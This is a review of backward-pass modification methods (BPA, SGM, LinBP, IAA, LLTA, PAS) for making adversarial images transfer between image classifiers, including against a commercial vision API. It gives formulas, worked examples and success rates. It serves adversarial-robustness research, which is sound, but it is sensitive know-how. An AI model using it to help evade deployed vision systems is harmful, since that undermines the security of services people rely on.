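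"Less truncation" is therefore a loose description of what BPA does at a ReLU. Wang, Tong and He chose SiLU because its derivative is smooth and follows the size of the input, mainly between −5 and 5, but they didn't test whether the reversal helps. With PGD and max-pooling unchanged, the average attack success rate on the six normally trained victims was 39.7% for SiLU's derivative and 37.6% for LinBP. They didn't compare SiLU's derivative with ConBP, so it isn't clear that SiLU is better than softplus.

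For max-pooling, BPA shares the gradient among all the positions in a window according to a softmax. If the window holds the values v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, position i receives the fraction

e^(t·vᵢ) / (e^(t·v₁) + e^(t·v₂) + … + e^(t·vₙ)).

The fractions always add up to 1, so the window passes back as much gradient as before. Where windows overlap, a position's gradient is the sum of its shares from each window. The number t is called the temperature, but a higher t makes the fractions less equal, which is the opposite of the usual convention.

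In a window holding 1, 2, 3 and 4, the values receive shares of about 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64 of the gradient at t = 1. At t = 10 the largest value receives more than 0.9999, which is nearly the same as ordinary max-pooling. At this higher temperature, the softmax rule differs noticeably from max-pooling only when values are close together. In the earlier example of a window holding 0.9, 1.0, 0.3 and −0.2, a temperature of 10 gives the 0.9 a share of 0.27 and the 1.0 a share of 0.73. The softmax rule thus gives gradient to a position whose value is close to the maximum and almost none to the others, a distinction that random replacement can't make.

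ConBP's derivative follows the same rule. ReLU outputs the larger of 0 and z, so it acts like max-pooling over those two numbers. The softmax share of z is then e^(tz)/(1 + e^(tz)), which equals the softplus derivative with β = t.

Wang, Tong and He used t = 10 for ResNet-50 and t = 1 for VGG-19. On ResNet-50, success rose with t until about 10, then stayed level up to 15, the highest value they tried. Success would presumably fall at much higher values, where the rule approaches ordinary max-pooling. BPA still beat plain MI at t = 0, where every position gets an equal share of the gradient. That gain probably came from the ReLU derivative, because giving equal shares is the same, up to a constant factor, as restoring every gradient that max-pooling sets to zero.

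They also offer a numerical argument that truncation makes the gradient imprecise. Moving the image a short distance ε along the gradient changes the loss J, and they call

(J(x + ε∇J) − J(x)) / ε

the relevance of the gradient to the loss. Over 1,000 images it averaged 149.23 for the exact gradient and 240.51 for BPA. But this measure doesn't correct for the gradient's length, and a longer vector moves the image further. A measurement on the surrogate alone also can't show whether the altered direction suits other networks better.

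### Success rates with BPA

The main experiments used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 5,000 ImageNet images that every victim classified correctly. Perturbations were limited to ε = 8/255, half the common limit of 16/255, and each attack took ten steps of 1.6/255. BPA and LinBP both changed the ReLUs from the start of the third stage onwards. Wang, Tong and He also tested defended networks, but the figures here exclude those results.

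The table shows attack success rates (%) against one normally trained victim, a DenseNet. VMI is a version of MI that corrects each gradient using 20 nearby images, and SSA alters the image's frequencies at random before computing the gradient.

| Attack | Exact gradient | SGM | LinBP | BPA | BPA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 36.86 | 51.66 | 59.34 | 70.70 | 11.36 |
| MI | 51.50 | 63.06 | 68.66 | 80.54 | 11.88 |
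| ILA | 58.02 | 65.20 | 71.98 | 81.74 | 9.76 |
| VMI | 68.82 | 77.56 | 77.44 | 85.44 | 7.88 |
| SSA | 60.46 | 70.22 | 75.02 | 76.24 | 1.22 |

With PGD, BPA nearly doubles the success rate of the exact gradient. Its lead over the next best method mostly shrinks as the underlying attack gets stronger, and with SSA it almost disappears. Against SENet, SSA succeeded 50.00% of the time with BPA and 49.58% with LinBP. The attack still failed on half the images, so a ceiling on success can't explain the small gap. VMI with an unmodified backward pass was also stronger than SSA on this DenseNet, yet BPA helped it more. Perhaps SSA's random changes to the image's frequencies correct some of the same faults as BPA.

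When combined with an attack that averages over rescaled copies of the image, BPA lost its lead on some victims. SGM fooled SENet 52.70% of the time and BPA 50.28%, though the two together reached 63.46%. The appendix also reports results for DI, TI and a third transformation attack, but BPA's figures are identical for all three on every victim, to two decimal places. At least two of the sets must be copying errors, so none of them is reliable.

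The settings may slightly favor BPA, because Wang, Tong and He ran SGM with γ = 0.5, whereas SGM's inventors found that ResNets did best with about 0.2. With PGD at the larger budget of 16/255, BPA still led, fooling Inception-v3 72.06% of the time, compared with 60.48% for LinBP and 49.62% for SGM.

BPA's advantage over LinBP on VGG-19 is unproven until someone compares both methods at their best settings. Against the ImageNet DenseNet, PGD succeeded with 25.82% of images crafted on VGG-19, LinBP with 27.60% and BPA with 47.98%. LinBP also barely improved on PGD against a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, raising success from 65.94% to 67.88%, while BPA reached 74.38%. But Guo and colleagues had reported 91.60% for LinBP with the same kinds of surrogate and victim and a slightly smaller budget. Their rate with the exact gradient was close to that of Wang, Tong and He, so the victim was probably about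 as hard to fool. Guo and colleagues used 100 steps, and may have chosen a better layer from which to linearise.

An ablation on ResNet-50, which switches on one part of the method at a time, shows how much each derivative contributes. The figures are average success rates (%) on the six normally trained victims.

| Derivatives changed | PGD | MI |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22.2 | 33.7 |
| Max-pooling only | 27.1 | 42.3 |
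| ReLU only | 39.7 | 51.5 |
| Both | 46.6 | 58.0 |

Most of the gain comes from smoothing the derivative of ReLU. Smoothing max-pooling still adds 5 to 9 points, which is a lot given that a ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer. Modern networks rarely use max-pooling, which is why Xie and colleagues did not smooth it and why this part of BPA has no effect on many newer surrogates.

The gain from smoothing ReLU's derivative comes mostly from layers near the output. Changing only the last ReLU improved transfer considerably. Changing earlier ones as well improved it further on most victim models but slightly reduced it on a few, such as PNASNet.

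Targeted attacks remained difficult. Wang, Tong and He ran them for 300 steps of size 1/255, using a loss computed from the logits. With PGD and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the DenseNet assigned the attacker's chosen label to 4.48% of images with the exact gradient, 15.08% with SGM, 16.08% with LinBP and 23.76% with BPA. Against Inception-v3, BPA raised the rate from 0.54% to 8.76%. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, BPA reached 19.44% against the DenseNet, while LinBP reached 3.44%, slightly below the 3.80% achieved with the exact gradient.

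### Why masking hurts and decay helps

The masking test seems to conflict with SGM. Masking gradient lowers transfer, but SGM raises transfer even though it also discards some gradient, by shrinking whatever passes through the residual modules.

One way to reconcile them is to compare the average direction of the gradients. Between two stages of a ResNet, the gradients from the skip connection and the residual module have already merged, so the mask affects both equally. If it zeroes each component with probability p, the average over many random draws is 1 − p times the exact gradient. The rest of the backward pass only multiplies and adds, so the same holds for the gradient at the image. Masking therefore adds noise without changing the average direction, while SGM changes the direction deterministically.

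Suppose two components contribute 0.6 and −0.5 to the gradient at one pixel value, so the exact sum is 0.1. If the mask drops each with probability ½, the sum is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.6, −0.5 or 0, with an average of 0.05. One draw in four reverses the step, but over ten steps these errors partly cancel, which may be why masking half the gradient does so little harm. Now suppose the 0.6 comes through a residual module and the −0.5 through its skip connection. With γ = 0.5, SGM gives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which would reverse the step every time.

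The results from combining the methods fit this account. With PGD, SGM alone averaged 33.8% on the six normally trained victims, BPA alone averaged 46.6%, and the two together averaged 56.0%. So an attacker can gain by restoring gradient at the ReLUs and max-pooling while also reducing the share that comes through the modules.

A direct test would average the masked gradient over many draws before each step. The loss of transfer should disappear if noise causes it, and remain if the missing gradient does. A second test would move the mask, zeroing components independently with probability 1 − γ inside every residual module and leaving the skip connections alone. On average this gives exactly SGM's gradient, so with enough draws it should raise transfer, even though it truncates more of the gradient. Neither group ran these experiments.

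## Skip paths through convolutions and automatic search for the best path (2022–2023)

SGM needs a decay factor, LinBP a starting layer, and BPA a temperature. Researchers initially set these values by hand and usually used one value for a whole network. From 2022, other groups used algorithms to choose the values. They began with residual modules and activations, and in 2023 Xu and colleagues added convolutions, whose derivative the earlier methods had left exact.

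### Steering towards untypical images

Zhu, Sun and Li introduced the intrinsic adversarial attack (IAA) in their 2022 paper *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective*. They noticed that a little random noise makes several networks misclassify certain images, and that adversarial examples crafted from these images transfer much better, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. They hypothesised that such images lie in low-density regions, where real images are rare and networks have learned little.

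A simpler explanation for this observation is that images whose predicted class noise can change probably lie close to the decision boundaries of several networks, so a small perturbation would move them across whether or not they are rare.

IAA adjusts the surrogate so that its gradient points, as far as possible, towards less typical images. This means increasing the alignment A, the measure that Wang, Mo and colleagues later used in their argument for SGM. Computing A directly would require the density p(x|y) of real images, which nobody knows. Score matching, the technique on which IAA draws, avoids the density through integration by parts. Let v be the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1. If the density falls to zero far from the data, then

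A = −E[v · ∇ₓ log p(x|y)] = E[∂v₁/∂x₁ + … + ∂vₙ/∂xₙ].

The right-hand side needs only the surrogate and a sample of images.

For ReLU networks, differentiating v at sampled images can give the wrong value for the right-hand side of the formula, because v can jump. Suppose the images of a class are single numbers with a standard normal distribution, and the attack always moves away from the centre, so that v is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. Since ∇ₓ log p is −x, the left-hand side is the average of |x|, about 0.80. The right-hand side is also 0.80, because v jumps by 2 at x = 0, where the density is about 0.40. Since v is constant on either side of zero, all of the alignment comes from the jump, and a program that differentiates v at sampled images would get zero every time.

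The gradient of a ReLU network also changes largely by jumps, wherever a unit switches on or off. A smooth activation spreads each jump over a range of inputs, where sampling can detect it. This is a reason to smooth ReLU in IAA, separate from restoring blocked gradient.

According to *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, IAA replaces ReLU with softplus and gives less weight to certain residual modules. ConBP also uses softplus, and SGM also reduces the weight of residual modules. Xu and colleagues report that IAA chooses its settings by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to predict which settings to try next.

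Descriptions of IAA differ on what else it changes. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* describes it as fine-tuning the surrogate, while Zhu, Sun and Li mention only changes to the activations and later layers of a given normal model. If softplus also replaces ReLU in the forward pass, the surrogate's predictions change slightly, and IAA isn't strictly a structure-based attack, although Xu and colleagues class it as one.

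In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) did fine-tune the surrogate for a later attack based on the same hypothesis. They scored the altered images with an energy score, which estimates from a classifier's outputs how typical an image is. By this score, their attack moved images further from the training distribution than PGD did. The evidence is indirect, because the score depends on the classifier's outputs, which any successful attack changes.

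### Many random backward passes

Fang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack*, gave different residual modules their own decay factors and varied these factors throughout the attack. They called the method LLTA and published it at a conference in 2022. For three blocks, the contribution to the gradient becomes

(1 + γ₃f₃′)(1 + γ₂f₂′)(1 + γ₁f₁′),

which is SGM's formula with three separate γ's.

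At each step, LLTA starts with every factor at 0.5 and searches for values that make the gradient at the image shorter. The argument for a short gradient comes from the linearity hypothesis. For a change δ to the image, the gap between the true loss and its linear approximation satisfies

|L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇ₓL| ≤ |L(x + δ) − L(x)| + |δ · ∇ₓL|,

so a shorter gradient lowers the last term. But lowering an upper bound need not lower the gap itself. The decay factors also act only in the backward pass, so the surrogate's loss is exactly as curved as before.

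In the three-block example from SGM, with derivatives of 0.8, −1.6 and 0.5, setting γ₂ = 0.625 makes the whole gradient zero. This is the shortest possible gradient, and it gives the attack no direction. A real gradient has too many components to vanish like this. But a signed step doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so shortening the gradient can help only by changing its direction.

LLTA next adds independent random noise between -0.5 and 0.5 to the tuned factors, and repeats this to get many backward passes through one surrogate. It pairs each set of factors with a copy of the image, applying DI's transformation to the copy half the time. Fang and colleagues call each pair a task, and use 20 support tasks and 10 query tasks.

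The last part of LLTA is meta-learning, which tests each update on tasks that were not used to compute it. LLTA averages the gradient over a few support tasks to get g_s and takes a temporary step of the full budget, δ′ = ε · sign(g_s). It then averages the gradient over the query tasks at the shifted image to get g_q. After five rounds, LLTA averages each gradient over the rounds, discards the temporary steps and moves the actual image a small step along sign(g_s + g_q).

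LLTA takes a lot of computation. The five rounds need 50 query gradients, and tuning the factors takes five iterations with five candidate changes each. Including the support tasks, one step of the attack takes more than 75 backward passes, compared with one for SGM. Fang and colleagues concede that LLTA is too slow for online use.

Tests of the method used 1,000 images, with ε = 16 and ten steps. The table shows success rates in per cent with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and the last column is the average over 11 normally trained victim models.

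| Attack | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 60.1 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 19.5 | 55.55 |
| MI | 80.0 | 87.2 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 77.22 |
| SGM | 86.8 | 86.1 | 55.0 | 45.4 | 77.18 |
| LinBP | 88.6 | 90.1 | 55.6 | 48.5 | 79.36 |
| LLTA | 93.2 | 92.9 | 72.5 | 66.7 | 86.67 |

LLTA is the only attack in the table that includes DI. When Fang and colleagues combined the others with MI, DI or both, LinBP's best average was 88.51% and SGM's was 88.31%. Both beat plain LLTA with a small fraction of its computation. LLTA with MI reached 92.24%.

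Removing one part of LLTA at a time shows that tuning the decay factors contributes less than adding random noise to them. Without tuning, when the noise was applied to fixed factors of 0.5, the average fell from 86.67% to 80.38%. Without the noise, it fell to 71.07%, which is lower than SGM with a single fixed factor, despite still using DI and meta-learning. Without meta-learning, it fell to 74.43%. The drop without noise suggests that a short gradient is a poor way to choose decay factors.

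Separate factors help a little. LLTA averaged 83.39% with one factor for the whole network, 84.83% with one for each of the four stages and about 86.6% with one for each residual layer. Most of its advantage over a hand-set factor seems to come from averaging over many backward passes.

Fang and colleagues also attacked the Google Cloud Vision API, a commercial service that returns a list of labels for an image. They counted an attack as successful if the clean image's top label disappeared from the list. Of 100 images, SGM succeeded on 22, LinBP on 37 and LLTA on 42. The five-image gap between LinBP and LLTA could easily be chance, but all three attacks fooled a system whose training data the attackers didn't know.

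### A skip path for convolutions

A convolution has no skip connection for SGM to favour. Backpropagation Path Search (PAS), which Xu and colleagues published in 2023, creates one by splitting the convolution's kernel, the grid of weights it applies at each position. They call the split SkipConv.

Take a kernel k and a skip kernel S, a 1 × 1 kernel in which every weight is 1. Zeros around S pad it to the size of k. A convolution is linear in its kernel, so convolving with S and with k − S and adding the results gives the same output as convolving with k. SkipConv then weakens the gradient through the remainder:

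conv(z; k) = conv(z; S) + γ · conv(z; k − S) + C,

where C = (1 − γ) · conv(z; k − S) passes no gradient back. The forward pass is unchanged. In the backward pass the convolution behaves as if its kernel were S + γ(k − S), or

γk + (1 − γ)S.

SkipConv therefore mixes the exact gradient with the gradient through S. The result is exact at γ = 1, and the learned weights have no influence on it at γ = 0.

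The skip kernel S sends the sum of all the input channels (the parallel grids of values in a layer) to every output channel. In the backward pass, every input channel at a given position therefore receives the same number, the sum of the gradients arriving at all the output channels. Xu and colleagues treat S as an identity, like the skip connection in a residual block, but a residual skip connection copies each input channel only to the same channel of the output.

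Consider a 1 × 1 convolution with two input channels, a and b, and two outputs:

0.5a − 0.2b and 0.1a + 0.3b.

Suppose the gradients arriving at the outputs are 1 and −2. The exact gradient for a is 0.5 · 1 + 0.1 · (−2) = 0.3, and for b it is −0.2 · 1 + 0.3 · (−2) = −0.8. The skip kernel passes back 1 − 2 = −1 to both. The remainder has weights (−0.5, −1.2) and (−0.9, −0.7), and passes back 1.3 and 0.2. With γ = 0.5, the result is

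(−1 + 0.65, −1 + 0.1) = (−0.35, −0.9),

so the first sign flips. A true identity would have passed back 1 to a and −2 to b. Mixing that equally with the exact gradient gives (0.65, −1.4), which has the same signs as the exact gradient.

In a wide layer, the channel sum can be much larger than the exact gradient. If 256 gradients of typical size 1, with random signs, arrive at the output channels, their sum has a typical size of about 16. If the kernel's weights have a typical size of 0.09, a common starting value for such a layer, the exact gradient at an input channel is only about 1.4. After weighting by γ, the channel sum is still the larger term unless γ is above about 0.92. Trained networks will differ from this estimate, but a γ of 0.5, which is moderate in SGM, may be drastic in SkipConv.

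### The rewritten ReLU

PAS also aims to let gradient through ReLUs, as LinBP does. Xu and colleagues rewrite ReLU as

ReLU(z) = a · (z + ReLU(−z)) + (1 − a) · ReLU(z),

where a is a number that they calculate from the layer's inputs. The output is correct for any a, because z + ReLU(−z) always equals ReLU(z).

For the same reason, the printed formula has the same gradient as an ordinary ReLU. For a positive input, z contributes a to the derivative and the last term contributes 1 − a, for a total of 1. For a negative input, z contributes a, ReLU(−z) contributes −a and the last term contributes nothing, for a total of 0. Letting a depend on the inputs doesn't change the gradient either, because a only weights two expressions that are always equal.

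The rewrite changes the gradient only if a stop-gradient makes ReLU(−z) a constant in the backward pass. The derivative then stays 1 for positive inputs and becomes a for negative ones. Xu and colleagues state that the constants in their formulas for convolutions and residual modules pass no gradient back, but they don't state this condition for ReLU, though they presumably intended it.

Xu and colleagues set a = ‖M‖₂/‖z‖₂, where M is the diagonal matrix of ReLU derivatives, as a substitute for LinBP's rescaling factor α that takes little computation. In the earlier example, a ReLU has inputs 3, −1 and 0.2 and receives gradients of 0.4, 5 and −0.1. If ‖M‖₂ is the square root of the number of active units, then a = 1.41/3.17 ≈ 0.45. With the stop-gradient, the layer passes back 0.4, 2.2 and −0.1, whereas an ordinary ReLU would block the middle value. They say that a reflects sparsity, the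 share of units that are off, but it also depends on the scale of the inputs. Doubling all three inputs halves a, although the same units stay on.

### Searching the graph

With these changes, the gradient can take many more paths to the image. Xu and colleagues represent the paths as a directed acyclic graph (one-way connections without loops) in which every residual module and every SkipConv remainder has its own weight γ. A path's weight is the product of the γ values along it.

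Suppose the module inside a residual block is a single convolution with a scalar weight of −1.6. Its skip kernel is then 1 and its remainder −2.6. If the module has weight γ_r and the remainder γ_c, the block contributes

1 + γ_r · 1 + γ_r · γ_c · (−2.6).

The first term skips the whole module, the second goes through the module but takes the convolution's skip path, and the third goes through the remainder. When both weights are 1, the terms sum to −0.6, the exact derivative. When both are 0.5, they sum to 0.85, whereas SGM with γ = 0.5 would give 0.2.

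ResNet-50 has 53 convolutions and 16 residual modules, so giving each its own weight means choosing 69 numbers. Trying just two values for each would take about 6 × 10²⁰ trials. PAS uses Bayesian optimisation instead, together with Hyperband, a procedure that gives more computation to promising trials. Each trial has three steps:

1. The search proposes a set of weights Γ for the surrogate's backward pass.
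2. PAS alters a set of images with a single step of size ε along the resulting signs.
3. It counts how many of them fool a validation model, a second network that the attacker owns. The fraction is the score for Γ.

In symbols, the score for N images is

s(Γ) = (1/N) · #{i : f_m(xᵢ + ε · sign(∇̃L(xᵢ, yᵢ))) ≠ yᵢ},

where f_m is the validation model and ∇̃L is the surrogate's gradient under Γ. The main experiments used VGG-19 for validation and ran 2,000 trials on 256 images for each surrogate. PAS then keeps the weights with the best score and uses them in an ordinary iterative attack.

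If every trial used all 256 images, the search would need 512,000 gradients, 51 times as many as a ten-step attack on 1,000 images. Xu and colleagues report that the search adds about 20 times the computation of such an attack. The difference may be due to Hyperband stopping poor trials early. The attacker runs the search once for each surrogate, so the extra computation matters less when they craft many images.

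With so few images, each score is noisy. Under the chi-square test that Xu and colleagues use, 256 images can reliably separate two paths with success rates near 50% only if the rates differ by almost 9 percentage points. They also scored two paths whose true success rates differed by 5 points on repeated samples of various sizes, and found that the better path usually ranked first with 200 to 300 images. The search can therefore find large improvements but can't reliably choose among the best few paths.

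Scoring paths with a single step takes little compute but may favour the wrong ones. Xu and colleagues compared two paths and found a gap between them at every number of steps from one to ten. Other changes to the backward pass are less consistent. For example, LinBP barely helped Guo and colleagues' single-step attack on ImageNet but more than doubled the success of their iterative attack, so a one-step score would have underestimated it.

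### PAS on normally trained victims

The table gives success rates in per cent on 5,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The ensemble attack and SVRE (stochastic variance reduced ensemble attack) also take gradients from VGG-19. SVRE aims to reduce the variation between the two networks' gradients. All the victims except ViT are convolutional.

| Attack | DenseNet-201 | SENet-154 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ViT |
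|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 51.00 | 26.32 | 23.50 | 22.58 | 18.72 | 5.10 |
| Ensemble | 56.68 | 38.64 | 27.56 | 30.68 | 24.06 | 6.16 |
| SVRE | 70.54 | 49.16 | 43.46 | 40.86 | 29.70 | 9.88 |
| MI | 75.79 | 53.00 | 46.50 | 43.32 | 33.08 | 15.28 |
| SGM | 82.76 | 61.90 | 53.16 | 49.24 | 43.30 | 11.72 |
| IAA | 95.06 | 82.46 | 76.34 | 71.04 | 58.34 | – |
| PAS | 96.76 | 84.98 | 83.82 | 78.82 | 77.18 | 50.26 |

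Xu and colleagues took the baselines' results from earlier papers instead of rerunning the attacks. Several of the figures for MI and SGM are a few points lower than in Wu and colleagues' own comparison, but the difference is too small to erase PAS's lead over either.

IAA comes much closer to PAS than SGM does. Averaged over the five convolutional victims, SGM reaches 58.1%, IAA 76.6% and PAS 84.3%. With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 taking its place among the victims, the averages are 64.6%, 87.2% and 90.4%. Without changing the convolutions, IAA achieves about 70% of PAS's gain over SGM with the first surrogate and almost 90% with DenseNet-201.

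PAS's most striking result is on ViT, where it succeeds more than three times as often as any other attack in the table. The DenseNet-201 results are similar, with 6.54% for I-FGSM, 17.66% for SGM and 51.74% for PAS. The search used only convolutional networks, so it can't have fitted its weights to transformers. There is no IAA figure for ViT, so it isn't clear how much of the gain an attacker could get without SkipConv.

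### The use of a second network

PAS has access to VGG-19, unlike plain I-FGSM. An attacker with two networks could attack both, which is why Xu and colleagues included the ensemble baselines. On Inception-v3, the plain ensemble reached 27.56% and SVRE 43.46%, compared with 83.82% for PAS. The ensemble attacks even use VGG-19's gradients, while PAS uses only the number of altered images that VGG-19 misclassifies.

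These ensembles are weak baselines, though. MI with ResNet-152 alone beats SVRE with both networks on every victim in the table. Wu and colleagues' three-network attack with SGM and DI scored 93.08% on Inception-v3, also better than PAS with either surrogate. It used one more network, so this doesn't settle which method makes better use of a second one. A fairer test would add SGM and DI to the two-network ensemble.

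Xu and colleagues repeated the search with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and different validation models, including ResNet-50 itself. That last run uses no second network, so it answers the objection better. The table gives the average success rates on normally trained victim models.

| Validation model | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 87.81 |
| VGG-19 | 90.43 |
| Inception-v3 | 91.05 |
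| ResNet-18 | 93.10 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.04 |

Without VGG-19, the result is only 2.6 points lower. Some of the higher figures may be partly due to overlap, since Inception-v3 is also one of the victim models and DenseNet-121 is a smaller model from the same family as another. Overlap can't explain why validation on the surrogate works so well.

Success on the surrogate is a surprising guide to success on other models, because iterative attacks that fool the surrogate almost every time often transfer badly. It probably works here because each path is scored after a single step. After ten steps, nearly every reasonable path would fool ResNet-50 close to 100% of the time, and the scores would be useless for ranking them. After one large step, even the exact gradient leaves plenty of room for improvement, as FGSM's results on ResNet-50 in Wang and colleagues' benchmark showed. A path can then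 score well only if its direction still raises the loss at the edge of the budget, where the local slope is no longer reliable. Such directions may depend less on fine details of the surrogate's loss. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that the one-step score acts as regularisation, which limits overfitting.

### Which parts of the search matter

Xu and colleagues also varied what the search could change, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-19 for validation. "Skip gradient" means weighting only the residual modules, as SGM does.

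| Backward pass | Success on normally trained victims (%) |
|---|---|
| Random paths | 33.34 |
| Searched, skip gradient only | 57.36 |
| Searched, SkipConv only | 76.16 |
| Searched, all changes | 90.43 |

The low figure for random paths fits the estimate that the channel sum can easily be much larger than the exact gradient. Adding skip paths is not enough, and badly chosen weights probably do more harm than good. The comparison is less clear as a test of Bayesian optimisation, because Xu and colleagues call this baseline a random search but attribute the result to randomly sampled paths. The figure could be for the best of 2,000 random paths or for a typical one, and the best would be much harder to beat.

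Searching for separate weights on the residual modules seems to gain little over setting one weight by hand. Fang and colleagues averaged 65.2% with ordinary SGM and the same surrogate on the five victim models common to both sets of experiments. If SGM transfers no better to ViT from ResNet-50 than from ResNet-152, including ViT would lower that average to about 56%, close to the 57.36% in the table. LLTA's small gain from extra factors also suggests that searching for weights helps little. If so, IAA's large lead over SGM must come mostly from something other than better decay factors, probably its smooth activation.

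SkipConv beats the skip gradient by almost 19 points, and the complete method adds another 14. Xu and colleagues attribute SkipConv's success to gradient from critical features that networks share. The ablation doesn't test this explanation or compare the all-ones kernel with other skip kernels. Comparing it with a true identity, where a convolution has equal numbers of input and output channels, would show whether summing the channels helps or whether any fixed path works equally well.

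There is no result for the ReLU rewrite alone either. If the code followed the printed formula, the rewrite did nothing, and the last 14 points came from searching over both kinds of weights together. The rewrite may account for some of those points if the code contained a stop-gradient. Running the full search with the ordinary ReLU derivative would show whether the rewrite contributed.

### The weights found

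In the best paths, the modules nearest the output usually have much smaller weights than the rest, so the gradient largely skips them. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' first experiment on ResNet-18 and with IAA, which also reduces the influence of later layers. SGM applies the same factor to every module, so it can't give the later ones smaller weights than the rest.

The weights of the middle modules follow no obvious pattern. Xu and colleagues infer that the search keeps gradient from certain layers, and they observe that it never skips several neighbouring modules in a row, which would lose too much information. Some of the irregularity may be noise, because the search has dozens of weights to set and its scores can shift by several points between samples of images. This makes it hard to distinguish between values for a module that has little effect on the score. Repeating the search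 on the same surrogate with different random seeds would show which weights recur.

To see how the new paths change the gradient, Xu and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a line from a blank image to the real one to credit each pixel with part of the prediction. The credit was spread over object and background with the exact backward pass, but concentrated on the object with PAS. They conclude that PAS makes the surrogate focus on the object, and that perturbing the object transfers better. But the surrogate's predictions are the same in both cases, so what it relies on to classify the image hasn't changed. Also, when the gradient isn't exact, the credits are no longer guaranteed to add up to the change in the output, which is the main guarantee of integrated gradients. The maps can show where PAS directs the perturbation, at least for the few images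 in the paper.

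## Extension to transformers and other architectures (2022–2026)

Researchers designed the attacks described so far for convolutional networks. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) reported that standard attacks transferred very poorly from vision transformers, even when the surrogate was large. It attributed this to the attacks computing the loss only from the final output and ignoring the class information in earlier blocks. Other groups kept the usual loss and changed how its gradient passes back through each block.

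### Inside a transformer block

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, usually 16 × 16 pixels each, so a 224 × 224 image gives 196 patches. It turns each patch into a vector called a token and often adds a class token, which it uses to make the prediction. A series of blocks then updates the tokens. Each block contains an attention module, which lets the tokens exchange information, followed by a small feed-forward network, or MLP, which processes each token separately. Each module has its own skip connection.

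The attention module uses learned weights to turn every token into a query, a key and a value. If these vectors form the rows of Q, K and V, and D is their length, the module computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√D), Z = AV.

Each row of the attention map A holds positive weights that sum to 1, so each token's output is a weighted average of all the values.

The earlier rules for ReLU, max-pooling and convolutions apply to few parts of a transformer. A standard transformer has no max-pooling, and its MLP typically uses GELU, one of the smooth activations on which LinBP did poorly in the 2023 benchmark. SkipConv could treat a layer that acts on single tokens as a 1 × 1 convolution, but it has no rule for the attention map, which changes with the image, unlike a convolution's kernel.

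Even some attacks that don't modify the network work less well with transformers. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that adding TI to the basic iterative method lowered its success on all eight transformers they tested. They point out that TI relies on a network responding similarly to shifted images, a property built into convolutions but mostly not into transformers.

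### SGM with two modules per block

SGM needs only skip connections, so it carries over easily. Let a′ and m′ be the derivatives of the attention module and the MLP. A block contributes (1 + m′)(1 + a′) to the exact gradient, and Wang, Mo and colleagues multiply each module's derivative by the decay factor:

(1 + γm′)(1 + γa′) = 1 + γa′ + γm′ + γ²m′a′.

One transformer block thus counts as two residual modules, so ViT-B, a common transformer with 12 blocks, has 24 modules and about 16.8 million backpropagation paths. Ignoring the sizes of the derivatives, the weighted average path length is 12 modules at γ = 1 and 9 at γ = 0.6.

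To check that skipping modules helps, Wang, Mo and colleagues repeated their ResNet-18 experiment on the end of ViT-B, again with VGG-19 as the victim. Attack success was highest when the gradient skipped both attention and the MLP, but the gain was only 2.32 points, compared with almost 10 on ResNet-18. Skipping attention alone helped more than skipping the MLP alone, and they suspect this is because attention picks up more features specific to the surrogate.

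On an Inception network, SGM acts on the parallel paths inside each block. In the example that Wang, Mo and colleagues give, one path has a single convolution, one has pooling and a convolution, one has two convolutions and one has three. If p₁′ to p₄′ are the derivatives of these paths, SGM replaces their sum with

γp₁′ + γp₂′ + γ²p₃′ + γ³p₄′.

Each convolution multiplies the derivative by γ, and pooling adds no factor. With derivatives of 0.5, 0.3, −0.4 and −0.7, the exact sum is −0.3. With γ = 0.6, the sum becomes 0.30 + 0.18 − 0.14 − 0.15, or about 0.18, so the signed step reverses.

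In a chain of such blocks, every path picks up at least one γ per block. This shared factor scales down the whole gradient without changing any sign, so only the paths' relative weights (1, 1, γ and γ²) matter. The best γ was about 0.6 on Inception-v3, much higher than the 0.2 on ResNet-50. Wang, Mo and colleagues suggest that stronger decay makes the gradient vanish along these paths, but the harm more likely comes from losing the longer paths' contribution.

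The table gives success rates (%) for PGD with and without SGM, using γ = 0.6, ε = 16 and ten steps. ConViT-B, TNT-S and Visformer-S are transformers, though Visformer-S replaces some transformer components with convolutional ones.

| Victim | ViT-B, PGD | ViT-B, SGM | Inception-v3, PGD | Inception-v3, SGM | ResNet-50, PGD | ResNet-50, SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 14.74 | 18.87 | 28.14 | 41.40 | 43.48 | 56.78 |
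| DenseNet-201 | 10.04 | 13.33 | 14.07 | 21.40 | 43.20 | 64.99 |
| Inception-v4 | 7.61 | 9.13 | 29.63 | 44.90 | 13.74 | 26.98 |
| ConViT-B | 17.07 | 22.72 | 2.12 | 3.60 | 2.78 | 7.92 |
| TNT-S | 25.99 | 32.57 | 10.04 | 17.17 | 13.26 | 23.88 |
| Visformer-S | 7.27 | 10.48 | 5.80 | 11.30 | 8.76 | 22.09 |

SGM helped in every case, but least with the transformer as the surrogate. Averaged over all ten victims, it added 3.6 points with ViT-B and 9.5 with Inception-v3. The choice of γ may limit the gain with ViT-B, because surrogates with skip connections did better with smaller values. Separate decay factors for attention and the MLP might also help, since transfer was highly sensitive to the attention factor.

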